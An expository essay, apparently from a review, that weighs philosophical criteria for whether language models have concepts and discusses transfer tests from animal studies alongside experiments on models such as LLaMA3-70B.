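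Quilty-Dunn rejects the condition. On this view, concepts are representations of a certain sort, and having them requires no particular mental ability. Perception already uses concepts to represent objects before a young creature can use them in inference. If that is right, a system could have a concept and be unable to show it, and failing Camp's test would prove only that the system could not do much with any concepts it had.

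### The parrot that says "red"

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in the 1950s that nobody can have the concept of a colour without having many other concepts as well. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, illustrated the point with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may become as reliable as any person, but on this view it still lacks the concept of red, just as a thermostat responds reliably to temperature without having the concept of temperature.

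According to Brandom, the parrot does not grasp what follows from what it says. A person who says that a ball is red knows that it is coloured, that it is not green all over, and that seeing it in daylight is a better reason for the claim than seeing it under a red lamp. Brandom's view, inferentialism, is that the content of a concept is its role in this kind of reasoning. To have the concept, a speaker must be able to tell, at least in part, what a claim that uses it commits them to, what would entitle them to make the claim, and what the claim rules out.

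This parrot is nearly the opposite of the stochastic parrot that Emily Bender and others described. Brandom's parrot responds to red things but can infer nothing from them, whereas a language model produces many inferences about red things, even if it works only with text and has no contact with them.

A model would fail Brandom's test if it agreed that a ball was scarlet but denied that it was red, or said that a lender had forgiven a debt and then advised the borrower to keep paying. Text is well suited to finding such failures, because people give reasons in words. But text cannot cover the whole requirement, because Sellars also included moves into language, such as seeing red and saying so, and moves out of it, such as saying "I shall stop" and stopping.

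Brandom also treats assertion as a social act. Someone who asserts something takes responsibility for it, so others may ask for a reason and hold the speaker to the answer. A model can write that it withdraws a claim, but unless its developers have given it some memory, it can make the same claim in the next conversation and nothing in the system will detect the conflict. It is therefore easier to show that a model follows the inferences people accept than to show that it is committed to any of them.

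### Concepts as a meeting point for mental systems

Most psychological research on concepts has studied how people sort things into categories, because it is convenient to show participants an object and record their response. Shea (2022) argued that using concepts to work something out when no object is present is just as important. Each concept gives access to a large body of information. Some of it consists of other thoughts, such as the thought that Paris is the capital of France. Getting the rest often requires simulation, in a broad sense. For example, someone who wonders whether a wardrobe will go up the stairs may imagine tilting it at the landing. In *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, Margolis praises this approach for treating concepts as a way of drawing on many specialised processes at once.

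The core of the account is general-purpose combination, which lets concepts from different areas of thought combine freely. A mental map may combine any direction with any distance, but it cannot combine either with a debt. A person can think of the £20 they owe the man who lives two miles north, and then use the map to plan a visit.

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replied to the philosopher Sarah Fisher, who had pointed out that language models lack many of the special-purpose systems in which people run simulations. The models do not seem to have sensorimotor representations or a map of space, and it is unclear whether they evaluate anything. Shea treated "concept" as a theoretical term that can have more than one useful definition. On a narrow definition, a system needs only the capacity for general-purpose combination, so young children, some computer systems and perhaps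 some animals would qualify. On a rich definition, it would also need working memory, control over its own attention, the ability to monitor its own thinking, and a "global playground" in which different kinds of representation fit together into one picture of a situation.

Shea does not insist on the rich definition, so a model that lacks simulations may still have concepts. But he regards their absence as a deep difference between people and current chatbots. He thinks the human mixture helps people with the frame problem, which is the difficulty of finding the relevant parts of what one knows without checking all of it. He is also unsure whether chatbots lack simulations completely. A model trained on text may learn that orange is closer to red than to blue, and so acquire something like a colour space, but he leaves open whether it could run simulations in that space.

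On the narrow definition, a model would fail if it could combine ideas only within familiar subjects, and varied questions could reveal that. The rich definition is much harder to test in text, because a correct answer about the wardrobe may come from a simulation of the wardrobe or from sentences in the training data about other furniture. Asking about an object with an unfamiliar shape makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

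### Symbolic behaviour in degrees

Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave up the yes-or-no question for a different reason. In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they took from Peirce the idea that a symbol always means something to someone. They proposed studying how a system takes part in the conventions that give symbols their meaning, and named six traits of how people do this. One trait is that the behaviour is graded, meaning that the others come in degrees. For example, a child can learn conventions from others long before inventing useful ones. The table lists the other five traits, with the researchers' verdict on the language models of 2021.

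| Trait | What it involves | Verdict on the models of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Learning a convention from a definition or an example | Largely present: a large model could use and conjugate a new verb after reading its definition |
| Constructive | Creating a new convention where one would help | Some success on request, such as finding that particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing all involve strings; little sign of doing it in pursuit of a goal |
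| Embedded | Treating each symbol as part of a system in which one change affects the rest | Partly present, but without the setting of a human life |
| Malleable | Changing what a symbol means when there is reason to | Some sensitivity to context; no deliberate changes |
| Meaningful | Using meanings to reason, and explaining why the reasoning holds | Some internal models of situations; little evidence of understanding their own reasoning |

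Santoro and colleagues concluded that these models were mostly passive recipients of other people's conventions, partly because designers had to build special arrangements before a model could go back over its own output. That judgement is now out of date. Griffiths and colleagues report that developers have since trained models directly to reason step by step in text. It is still useful to test, as Santoro and colleagues suggested, whether a model invents a term, without being asked, to make an explanation clearer, whether a team of programs develops a vocabulary that hides its plans from opponents, or whether a model devises a new mathematical concept because a proof requires it.

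A system would do badly on this criterion if it kept using a word in its old sense after both sides had agreed on a new one. Of all the criteria, this one is best suited to tests in text, because it concerns behaviour. Santoro and colleagues hold that if some inner representation is essential to using symbols, it should affect what the system can do. Block's machine is a problem for them, because a purely behavioural standard must rate it highly. They could answer that people change meanings for a purpose and the machine has none, but a transcript does not show whether a system has a purpose.

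### The octopus and the dictionary

Most of the criteria so far concern how a system handles ideas, whatever the ideas are about. Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning requires reference to things. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the line and answers in place of one islander. It does well until the other islander says a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

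Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, objects that Bender and Koller's octopus story does not support its conclusion. Most people know what sticks and bears are but could not give useful advice on fighting off a bear. An octopus that had listened for years to two experts on the subject could give excellent advice without ever seeing a stick. The octopus's failure in the story therefore shows a lack of practice with one topic. Bender and Koller can still reply that even the well-informed octopus would not know what its advice was about, but then they are no longer predicting a failure that anyone could observe.

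In *Language writ large*, a written dialogue with GPT-4, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, makes an argument that does not depend on the octopus failing. He starts from how people learn words. A definition helps only a reader who already knows what the defining words refer to. The reader may have learned some of those words from other definitions, but the chain has to end somewhere. Harnad thinks it ends in categories that people learn by sensing things, acting on them and finding out what happens, as when they learn which things are good to eat. Words such as "democracy" depend on these categories indirectly, through other words.

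A dictionary has no such base, although it is useful to readers who have one. Harnad says the same of GPT-4, which can give a user a grounded concept by explaining a new word, even though none of the words in the explanation are grounded for GPT-4 itself. Every system that deals only in text fails this criterion, however well it writes, so no written answer could show that a system meets it.

Harnad prefers a version of Turing's test in which a robot must also handle objects as a person would. He argues that the man in Searle's Chinese Room can do everything a conversation program does, but could not become the robot by carrying out its program, because sensing and moving are more than computation. A model that accepts images or controls a robot's arm partly meets this requirement. Harnad adds that understanding also feels like something, and that even the robot test cannot detect this feeling.

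Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion by formal means. Let *h* be a person's situation when they ask a question. *P*_human(*h*) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable writing, and *P*_AI(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The model succeeds when

*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*),

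and hallucinates when its answer supports a claim outside the human set. Their diagram has an arrow for human experience of the world and none for the model's, so they conclude that models do not solve the grounding problem but get around it by using content that people have already grounded.

The definition of hallucination is useful, but the diagram cannot settle the dispute. It has the human reader interpret the model's answer and deliberately leaves out how the model computes. The analysis therefore assumes, rather than demonstrates, that the model does no interpreting of its own.

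### Butlin's argument from function

Harnad's argument leaves open whether each thinker needs its own experience or can rely on another's. Butlin argued in 2021 that a chatbot could share human concepts without any senses, but that a pure text predictor such as GPT-3 could not, because the two systems have different purposes.

Butlin adopts a theory of representation on which part of a system represents skin only if that part has the function of carrying information about skin. A part's function depends on the function of the whole system. GPT-3's function was to continue texts, which required information about words. It could say that Richard I was king of England before John, but Butlin thought this could be explained by the model representing which sentences were common. He expected it to repeat common mistakes just as readily. A chatbot designed to diagnose patients succeeds only if it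 gets the patient's condition right, so information about skin and rashes is useful to it, even if all of that information arrives as text.

Butlin held that to have the concept of a rash, a system must represent rashes and also be capable of systematic recombination, which he expected of useful chatbots. He cited social externalism as a reason to think that their concepts would match ours. On this view, other people's use of a word helps to fix what a speaker's concept refers to. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the man is mistaken, but his suspicion is still about arthritis because he uses the word as part of a community in which doctors know what it means.

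Butlin thought a chatbot could borrow reference in the same way. If it calls a pen mark a tattoo and changes its use of the word when the user corrects it, it is deferring to people who know better, as the man with the sore thigh would. It could also track headaches by relying on what patients report, as someone who cannot recognise a curlew's call can rely on a friend who does. Butlin argued that a machine that has never felt pain would at most lack a special concept of a headache, open only to those who have had the experience. It could still have a concept good enough to understand the word, as a person blind from birth can understand "red".

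The part of the argument about GPT-3 is open to an objection. Butlin holds that a system represents whatever information helps it do its job. If keeping track of a patient's condition through a long case report helps to predict the next sentence, then a text predictor has a use for information about the patient. A system that repeats common mistakes could still represent this information, since it could represent both the facts and what people usually say about them. Whether any model does so depends on its internal states.

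### Models that act through tools

In 2021, chatbots and language models were easy to tell apart. Most chatbots are now language models with further training, and many can search the web, run programs and operate other software. Whether this meets Butlin's criterion depends on his distinction between proper and expedient functions. A proper function guided how a thing was made or modified, while an expedient function is a use that had no influence on the thing's form, such as holding doors open with a brick. Butlin argued that only proper functions determine what a system represents.

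Connecting a model to a tool is therefore not enough to meet Butlin's condition. If a hospital links a pure text predictor to its appointment system without changing the weights, making appointments is only an expedient function of the model, even though somebody designed the combination for that purpose. If developers instead adjust the weights according to whether the appointment was made or the program ran, the outcome shapes what the model tends to do. That training meets the condition for appointments or programs, but not for rashes.

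It is doubtful whether training on human ratings can establish reference, because raters reward answers that seem right to them, and a model can earn a good rating by being convincing without being accurate. According to Gubelmann, however, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that this kind of training can establish reference, because it connects the model causally with what people say about the world.

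So some current models probably meet the condition for some concepts, but we can't tell which from their text without knowing how developers trained them. Two models with identical weights would give identical answers, but they could differ on this criterion if only one had reached those weights by training on prediction alone. Anyone who thinks that concepts depend only on how a system works now will count that against Butlin's theory.

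### Meaning from conceptual role or from norms of use

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give a more radical reply to Bender and Koller in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They deny that meaning requires reference, pointing out that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", though neither exists. Ordinary words raise the same problem. If a country issued postage stamps made of glass, or stamps too small to see, people would still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. On this theory, the meaning of a word is its conceptual role, or its relations to other concepts such as payment and delivery. So when credit cards became a way of paying, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

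Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these roles because human concepts produced it, just as the moon's motion reveals gravity because gravity produces it. On their view, reference is an optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. The octopus lacks the part that concerns what a coconut looks like, but it has other parts, so it has some of the word's meaning.

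A system would fail this criterion if its internal states did not stably connect "stamp" with letters or payment. Its text answers are evidence about those states, but Piantadosi and Hill hold that only examining the states can settle what a model means. Relations between concepts may also not be enough to determine what the concepts are about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where a different chemical fills the rivers and people call it "water". Before anyone knew chemistry, the word could play the same role there as on Earth and still refer to a different substance. The theory works better for stamps and debts, which people define by what they do with them, than for water.

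Gubelmann, following Brandom, holds that meaning comes from the norms of a community. "This is a dog" has a meaning and "tkr br drkg" has none because English speakers accept certain uses of the first and have no use for the second. People who follow these norms leave patterns in their writing, and a model can infer the norms from those patterns. On this view, nothing else has to connect words to the world, so the grounding problem does not arise.

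Gubelmann adds that the success of language models since 2020 favours his theory, which sets no limit in principle on what they can do with language. That success counts against anyone who predicted that they would fail, but not against Harnad, who grants that GPT-4 performs astonishingly well but denies that it understands. A model could also infer a norm without being subject to it, just as an anthropologist can work out the rules of a religion without joining it. Gubelmann leaves open whether language models understand what they write.

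His argument also depends on how models work. The grounding problem first arose for theories on which the mind manipulates inner symbols. He sees no reason to attribute such symbols to language models, partly because he found no solid evidence that the models were systematic. Griffiths and colleagues have since described such evidence. They do not think systematic behaviour requires inner symbols, so his conclusion may still hold, but he can no longer rely on models being unsystematic.

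### Three systems compared

The criteria lead to different conclusions about the same systems. Brandom's parrot can be compared with two hypothetical systems that receive only text, a text predictor and a triage system. Both recombine ideas freely, form their own hypotheses and draw the right conclusions, but only the triage system was trained on whether its diagnoses proved correct. The concept in question is red for the parrot and a rash for the other two. The parrot has no full concept of red under any of the criteria, though it has a link to red things, the kind of link Harnad finds missing in the other two.

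| Criterion | Parrot | Text predictor | Triage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence from the stimulus | No | Yes | Yes |
| Place in a web of reasons | No | Yes for inferences, doubtful for commitments | Yes for inferences, doubtful for commitments |
| General-purpose combination, narrow definition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Combination with simulation and a global playground | No | No | No |
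| Symbolic behaviour in degrees | Slightly receptive | Several traits, each to some degree | Several traits, each to some degree |
| Sensorimotor grounding | A link to red things, but no statements about them | No | No |
| Function | Represents red, but not as a concept | No | Yes |
| Conceptual role | Hardly any | Yes, in large part | Yes, in large part |
| Norms of use | No | Can infer them from text | Can infer them from text |

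## Testing whether a concept carries over to new cases

By most of these criteria, a thinker that has a concept should be able to apply it to new cases. Researchers have tested animals for this ability since the 1960s, because animals such as pigeons cannot explain what they know. In a transfer test, they train an animal on some instances of a category and then see how it responds to others. Their experiments also showed how such tests can mislead, and the same problems arise with language models.

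### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons photographs. Pecking a key sometimes brought grain if the photograph contained people, and never if it did not. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) later wrote that the birds learned the difference rapidly and well. The birds also responded correctly to photographs they had never seen. Other experimenters had similar success with trees, chairs, cars and flowers.

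According to Dittrich and Adam (2010), Herrnstein and Loveland first suggested that the pigeons found the task easy because they already had a concept of people and only had to apply it to the photographs. Dittrich and Adam doubt that birds see photographs as we do. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 310 million years ago, and their visual systems have developed separately since then. A pigeon might therefore sort the pictures correctly without seeing anything in them as a person.

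The birds could have remembered individual pictures, but the new photographs at least showed that they were not simply doing that. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) describe a 1984 experiment by Vaughan and Greene in which pigeons learned to discriminate 320 pictures. The experimenters had randomly assigned 160 to a positive set and 160 to a negative set, so there was no rule to discover. A transfer test would have been impossible because a new picture would have had no correct answer. The birds had to remember each picture, or some detail of it, much as neural networks have memorised random labels. A good score on the training pictures is therefore no evidence of a concept, even if there are hundreds of them.

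A pigeon that sorts new photographs correctly can't be relying on memory of whole pictures, but it may still be responding to surface likeness. A chapter in *Avian Visual Cognition* reports that pigeons almost always generalise very well to new instances, yet in many cases may be sorting the pictures by details unrelated to the concept. Greene found that pigeons trained to pick out pictures of people relied mostly on features that nobody had identified. If most of the pictures of people showed towns and most of the others showed countryside, a bird could do well on new photographs by responding to straight edges. To test for this, an experimenter would need pictures that break the pattern, such as an empty street and a person alone in a field.

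Pigeons had much more trouble with a category that depends on a relation. After 49 sessions, they had not learned to sort 80 drawings by whether a dot lay inside a closed curve. They succeeded only after the experimenters coloured the inside bright red, then a darker red, and finally black to match the outside. Even then, the birds had limited ability to sort new drawings. Success with people or trees therefore gives little reason to expect success with "inside".

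### Sherman, Austin and Lana

An experiment with chimpanzees came closer to excluding both memory and surface likeness. The animals communicated with lexigrams, abstract shapes on a keyboard that look nothing like the things they stand for. Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980, *Reference*) taught three chimpanzees to label three edible things as "foods" and three inedible things as "tools". They then showed the chimpanzees only the lexigrams for many other objects. Sherman and Austin could sort these into foods and tools, but Lana could not.

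The experimenters scored only the first trial with each object, so the chimpanzees could not learn the answers during the test. The trials were blind, which guarded against unintended signals like those that had helped Clever Hans. Because the chimpanzees saw lexigrams instead of objects, they could not rely on the look or smell of food, and a lexigram's appearance does not show whether it names a food or a tool. A chimpanzee had to work out what the lexigram stood for and then which category that thing belonged to.

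Lana had already learned a large number of associations between lexigrams and objects or activities in earlier work, so her failure did not come from a lack of vocabulary. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues concluded that apes can use symbols much as people do "without comprehending their representational function". Three animals with different training histories are too few to show why Lana failed. But anyone who had only watched the three use their keyboards might have credited them all with the same understanding.

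The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, in *Symbols Aren't Simple*, attributed Sherman and Austin's ability to their earlier training. To request something, they had to press two lexigrams, a "verb" such as "give" and the name of a food or drink. They started with two verbs and four foods or drinks, and learned each correct pair separately. When the experimenters offered all six lexigrams at once, some chimpanzees kept repeating the last pair they had learned, while others strung all the options together. Six lexigrams allow 30 ordered pairs without repeats. Training had covered only four of these and had not shown that the rest were wrong.

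The experimenters trained out the errors over thousands of trials, then introduced new foods with new lexigrams. Sherman and Austin used the new lexigrams correctly the first time or after a few mistakes, whereas earlier they had needed hundreds of trials.

Deacon thinks that each lexigram was at first linked to its food separately, so losing one association would hardly have affected the rest. By the end, the lexigrams formed a system in which what each one referred to depended on which others it could combine with, and a new food lexigram already had a place in that system. He uses Peirce's terms, calling the first kind of link an index and the second a symbol, but his view is close to Cassirer's in that an arbitrary, learned link is not enough to make a symbol. He admits that his account of what the chimpanzees were thinking is fantasy, though he believes it agrees with the experimenters'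 own view.

The small size of the system made the task easier, because a new lexigram could fit into it in only a few ways. A chimpanzee guessing between two categories would be right about one new item half the time, but right about ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. The number of new cases therefore matters as well as how novel they are.

Transfer is evidence of a concept only if neither memory of the training cases nor surface similarity to them could have produced the right answers. This is harder to ensure for a language model than for a pigeon, because the experimenters chose every slide the birds saw, but nobody can remember everything in the trillions of words a model was trained on.

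### A reverse dictionary for language models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, asked whether language models work as lookup tables that map descriptions rigidly to words. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which one has to find the word that fits a description. "A round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and "Earth's natural satellite" should both lead to "moon", although the two descriptions share no words.

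Each prompt contained some examples, each with a description, an arrow and the right word. It ended with another description and an arrow, and the model had to supply the word. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected word or a listed synonym. The descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. The researchers drew the examples from a fifth of these and tested the model on the rest.

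The experiments mainly used LLaMA3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. This version had only been pretrained to predict text, so its answers did not depend on posttraining. It named 79.51% of the objects correctly after one example and 89.45% after 24. Further examples made little difference.

The model probably had what it needed after pretraining, and the extra examples made it clearer what kind of answer to give. The improvement does not show that the model learned new concepts from the prompt, because an example about a spoon contains no information about the moon. The researchers found similar trends in 66 other models with open weights. Larger models generally did better, so a bigger and newer one would probably score higher on the same test.

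They also varied the descriptions and the range of concepts. The table gives LLaMA3-70B's results.

| Test items | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everyday objects, original descriptions | 89.45% |
| The same objects, descriptions written by GPT-3.5 | 83.00% |
| The same objects, original descriptions with all the words shuffled | 77.52% |
| 21,402 concepts from the lexical database WordNet, including verbs and adjectives | 71.59% |

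The second row is evidence against the simplest version of the stored-pairs explanation, because a model that had memorised each description with its word would have done worse when the wording changed.

The third row is less encouraging. Putting a description's words in random order removes the information about how the things it mentions are related, but accuracy fell by only 12 percentage points. For most objects, knowing which words the description contained was enough. People could no doubt also guess "moon" from "satellite", "natural" and "Earth's" in any order. The test is therefore a weak measure of the ability to combine words, and a model could do well on it while confusing "dogs chase cats" with "cats chase dogs".

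### Misleading labels

To test the lookup hypothesis more directly, Xu and colleagues put a wrong answer in the prompt. They paired the description they were about to ask about with a capital letter, a random string of letters or the name of another object. When this was the only example, LLaMA3-70B copied the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples about other objects, the model copied the wrong label less often and increasingly gave the right word.

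Suppose a prompt pairs "Earth's natural satellite" with the letter K and then asks about the same description. If this is the only example, the model answers "K". If the prompt also includes correct descriptions of a spoon, a ladder and a goat, the model becomes more likely to answer "moon". The misleading example is the same in both prompts, so the other examples must have changed its effect. They would not change it if the model had only a list of independent associations, like the one Deacon attributes to the chimpanzees early in their training.

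Another result counts against simple copying. When the prompt included the correct word for the description being tested, LLaMA3-70B became slightly less accurate as the researchers added other examples, and it eventually did worse than its average when the answer wasn't in the prompt. A program that only searched the prompt would have been right every time. The researchers suggest that the other concepts interfered with the relevant example. Whatever the cause, the decline is also a failure, since a person probably wouldn't get worse at a question after being told the answer.

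These experiments rule out a lookup table whose entries are in the prompt, but not one stored in the weights. The correct examples may only show the model that the task is to name objects, and the model may then retrieve a word that it associated with the description during training.

"Moon" is also not clearly the better answer. A person who saw the letter K next to the description might take it for a new name or a code and answer "K", no matter how many ordinary examples surrounded it. In a test with an invented word, researchers would count answering with the new label as success. The shift from "K" to "moon" shows that how the model treats a label depends on the context, but not that the model has corrected a mistake.

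The smaller LLaMA3-8B also moved from copying towards the right words, but it never regained its normal accuracy and did especially badly when the misleading labels were meaningless letters. The researchers infer that the ability to use other concepts as a guide emerges in more capable models. That may be right, but they ran this test on only two models, both from the same family.

### A stable pattern of similarities

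For each description, Xu and colleagues also recorded the activations in the model's second-to-last layer at the arrow, just before the model produced a word. They then measured how similar these activations were for every pair of objects and put the results in a table *M*, where *M*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between objects *i* and *j*.

Let *X* and *Y* be the sets of activations that the model produces with two different sets of examples in the prompt. The alignment between them is

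*A*(*X*, *Y*) = ρ(upper(*M*_X), upper(*M*_Y)),

where "upper" lists the entries above the diagonal, so that each pair of objects counts once, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the entries in the two lists. If the moon is closer to the sun than to a spoon in one table, it should be closer in the other as well. If the order is the same for all pairs, the alignment is 1.

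The researchers compared the model's activations with those from prompts with 120 examples. Alignment rose from 0.800 with one example to 0.970 with 24, and two other measures gave similar results. They concluded that the model has a structure of relations between concepts that does not depend on context, and that it has abstracted away from surface details.

The claim that the structure "does not depend on context" is true in a limited sense. The researchers changed the examples in the prompt but kept the same descriptions of the objects being compared. A model that responded consistently to the wording of each description would also produce a stable table, so the result does not prove that the structure is independent of wording.

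Another problem is that the activations were recorded at the arrow and close to the end of the network, so they may largely reflect the word the model is about to produce. As the model names more objects correctly, it produces more of the same words whatever the examples are, and this alone would make the tables more alike. It would also help explain why alignment and accuracy rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.976.

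Models that got more than 70% of the words right had similar structures, while the structures of those below 50% varied. The more closely a model's structure matched that of LLaMA3-70B, the better it did on a range of other language and reasoning tests (ρ = 0.831). Good conceptual structure may cause good performance, but models with more parameters and training data tend to have both.

The researchers acknowledge that a language model, which works token by token, may not draw on these representations when it writes ordinary text. They think this might explain why models that do well on their test can still be bad at reasoning or at combining concepts.

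### Comparison with human judgements

If the structure reflected only habits of wording, it might not match people's judgements about the things themselves. Xu and colleagues checked the structure against several sets of human judgements. In one set, people rated how similar two words are in meaning, rather than how strongly they associate them. Coffee and a cup, for example, go together but are not much alike. The similarities from LLaMA3-70B had a correlation of 0.776 with these ratings, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed list of numbers.

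In another set, people had seen pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. A random guess would be right a third of the time. Because people disagree, even the best possible prediction would match only about 68% of their individual choices. The model's similarities predicted 52.41% of the choices, a little over halfway from chance to that ceiling, even though the model was trained only on text and the people were looking at pictures.

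But the researchers also tried "sense vectors", a lookup table that gives each dictionary sense of a word its own fixed list of numbers, and these predicted 49.71% of the choices. Agreement with human similarity judgements is therefore not enough to show that a model does more than look things up, although LLaMA3-70B had a much larger lead on the word ratings.

Ratings that depend on context are a better test. A cheetah might get a 5 out of 5 for speed compared with other animals, but only about a 3 for size. To obtain such ratings, the researchers gave the model examples of the two extremes and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other:

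*v*_size = *h*_whale − *h*_ant.

They then placed the other animals along this direction. They did the same for 52 combinations of a category and a feature. The correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of these, and the median was 0.817. Fixed word vectors can also make such predictions, but did worse in most cases.

The model's similarities were least accurate where people had relied on how things look, especially their colour, but also their texture and shape. The researchers compare this with findings that people blind from birth differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour. Harnad and other defenders of grounding would expect this gap, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of a lemon, just as a similar gap wouldn't show that a blind person lacks it.

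The researchers also found that the activations could predict brain activity in three people looking at pictures of the objects, especially in the parts of the visual system that respond to categories such as faces and places. This is further evidence that the model's similarities are not specific to text, though it does not show that the model uses them as a person does.

### Definitions the model may have read

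THINGS contains common objects, chosen to represent those that speakers of American English name every day. All of them have entries in WordNet, which has been online for many years. LLaMA3-70B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, which may well have included these definitions and many others for the same words. The pigeon experiments would have had a comparable problem if the birds had spent years looking at photographs beforehand.

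The descriptions by GPT-3.5 only partly solve this problem. They make it unlikely that the model was recalling whole sentences, but a new description of a ladder will still contain words such as "rungs" and "climb", which often occur near "ladder" in text. A model could use such clues to get many answers right through surface generalisation, and the good results with shuffled words suggest that it may have done so.

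The study gives good evidence that LLaMA3-70B can connect many different descriptions with one word and that it does not merely copy from its prompt. It gives much weaker evidence that the model can form a concept it did not already have. Testing that requires concepts that could not have been in the training text.

### Invented words

Using an invented word is the simplest way to meet this requirement. An experimenter can introduce the word with a definition or with examples, and the two methods test different things.

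Giving a model the definition of a made-up word tests whether it can build a new concept out of familiar ones. The models that Santoro and colleagues assessed could use a new word in a plausible sentence, but one such sentence is weak evidence, because a model can borrow words from the definition. A better test is to have the model classify cases, including some that resemble the definition but don't fit it. Suppose a "nolt" is a bridge that someone crosses only on the way home. A bridge beside the person's house that they cross every morning and evening is not a nolt, although its description shares more words with the definition than the descriptions of many real nolts would.

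Any finite set of examples fits many different concepts, so the learner has to choose among them. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, two learners are told that "1,2 → 3" is a valid string. One might expect "3,4 → 5" to be valid as well, thinking of the number line. The other might prefer "3,4 → 3" because it shares more characters with the original. The learners have different inductive biases, meaning assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations to others, and neither has made a logical error.

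A test that gives a model examples has to measure whether it generalises from them as people would. Griffiths and colleagues report that neural networks trained from scratch often rely on shallow rules of thumb, but extensive pretraining can give them more useful biases. With meta-learning, networks have learned to use new words after seeing a few examples. They have also learned artificial languages, each defined by formal rules, from small numbers of strings.

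This quick learning depends on extensive pretraining. A person learns a language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, a tiny fraction of what a large language model is pretrained on, and models trained on only that much text are much less capable. This is a serious objection to treating language models as models of how children learn. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they can acquire a concept from a few examples after pretraining, since adults also bring years of experience to each new word.

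### New combinations of familiar parts

Invented words test whether a learner can take in a new element, while recombination tests present familiar elements in new combinations. The best-known early example of a recombination test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. A neural network had to translate simple commands into sequences of actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK.

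The networks of the time did very well when the researchers trained them on a random selection of commands and tested them on the rest. They almost always failed on commands like "jump twice" when the training data included other verbs in every kind of combination but "jump" only on its own. Anyone who understands "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice". The commands in the random test were new, but they were so similar to those in training that they didn't test whether the networks had separate concepts of jumping and of doing something twice. The pigeons' new photographs were also too similar to the ones in training to test for a concept.

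The networks also had trouble with commands longer than those they had been trained on. Griffiths and colleagues point out that people struggle with some long inputs too, such as sentences with several nested clauses, and that linguists usually attribute this to limits on memory. The same explanation may apply to some of the networks' failures. Researchers have since improved performance on long sequences with meta-learning and better ways of representing each item's position. Meta-learning has also helped networks, even small ones, handle familiar words in new combinations.

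Pretrained models recombine the elements of grammar with some success. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. A structure can be new because it is ungrammatical, as in "the dog are barking", but most of the new sentences were grammatical. Griffiths and colleagues add that models are less reliable about meaning than about syntax, since they often produce grammatical sentences that are false. New syntactic structure alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has concepts.

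Image generators make failures of combination easier to see. They can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but they may go wrong when a prompt gives many attributes, describes a rare combination or assigns different properties to different objects. For example, a generator asked for a red cube and a blue ball may draw a blue cube and a red ball. The picture contains every requested shape and color but pairs them incorrectly. An examiner who checks only whether a model's answer mentions the right things may miss the same kind of error.

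Griffiths and colleagues call for tests that differ enough from the training data and are fair to both people and machines. They also want researchers to compare kinds of errors as well as scores. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk by a cognitive scientist, recommends adapting tests designed for animals, infants and people with brain injuries. According to its abstract, which has not been peer reviewed, current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

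If so, we learn less when a language model passes a test than when a chimpanzee does. When the chimpanzee Sherman sorted the names of foods and tools, researchers could use what they knew about other primates to judge what else he could probably do. They have no such knowledge about language models, so a model's success with nolts is not a good reason to expect it to succeed with jumping twice.

### Rules that no training document states

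All these tests supply the new concept in a single prompt or a set of exercises. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could work something out from facts scattered across its training data. They fine-tuned a language model on documents that identified a city only by a code and stated only its distances from known cities.

After training on documents that gave distances between an unknown city and known ones, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, with none of the distances in the prompt. A single distance only places the unknown city on a circle around a known one. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance determines which point is correct. So the documents together implied the answer, although no single document contained it.

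Experiments with other kinds of hidden structure gave similar results. Models trained on the outcomes of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unnamed function could state what the function was and work backwards from an output to an input.

Stored pairs cannot explain these answers, because the training data did not pair the code with the name "Paris". Surface similarity is an unlikely explanation too, since a question about a city's food looks nothing like a statement about distance. It seems more likely that training connected the code to the model's existing representation of Paris, which the model could then use to answer other questions.

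But connecting a code to an existing representation does not create a new concept. The model had been trained on text about Paris before the city was given a code, so it learned only which city the code stood for. The unnamed functions are a little closer to new concepts, though a model can define a simple one with arithmetic it has already learned.

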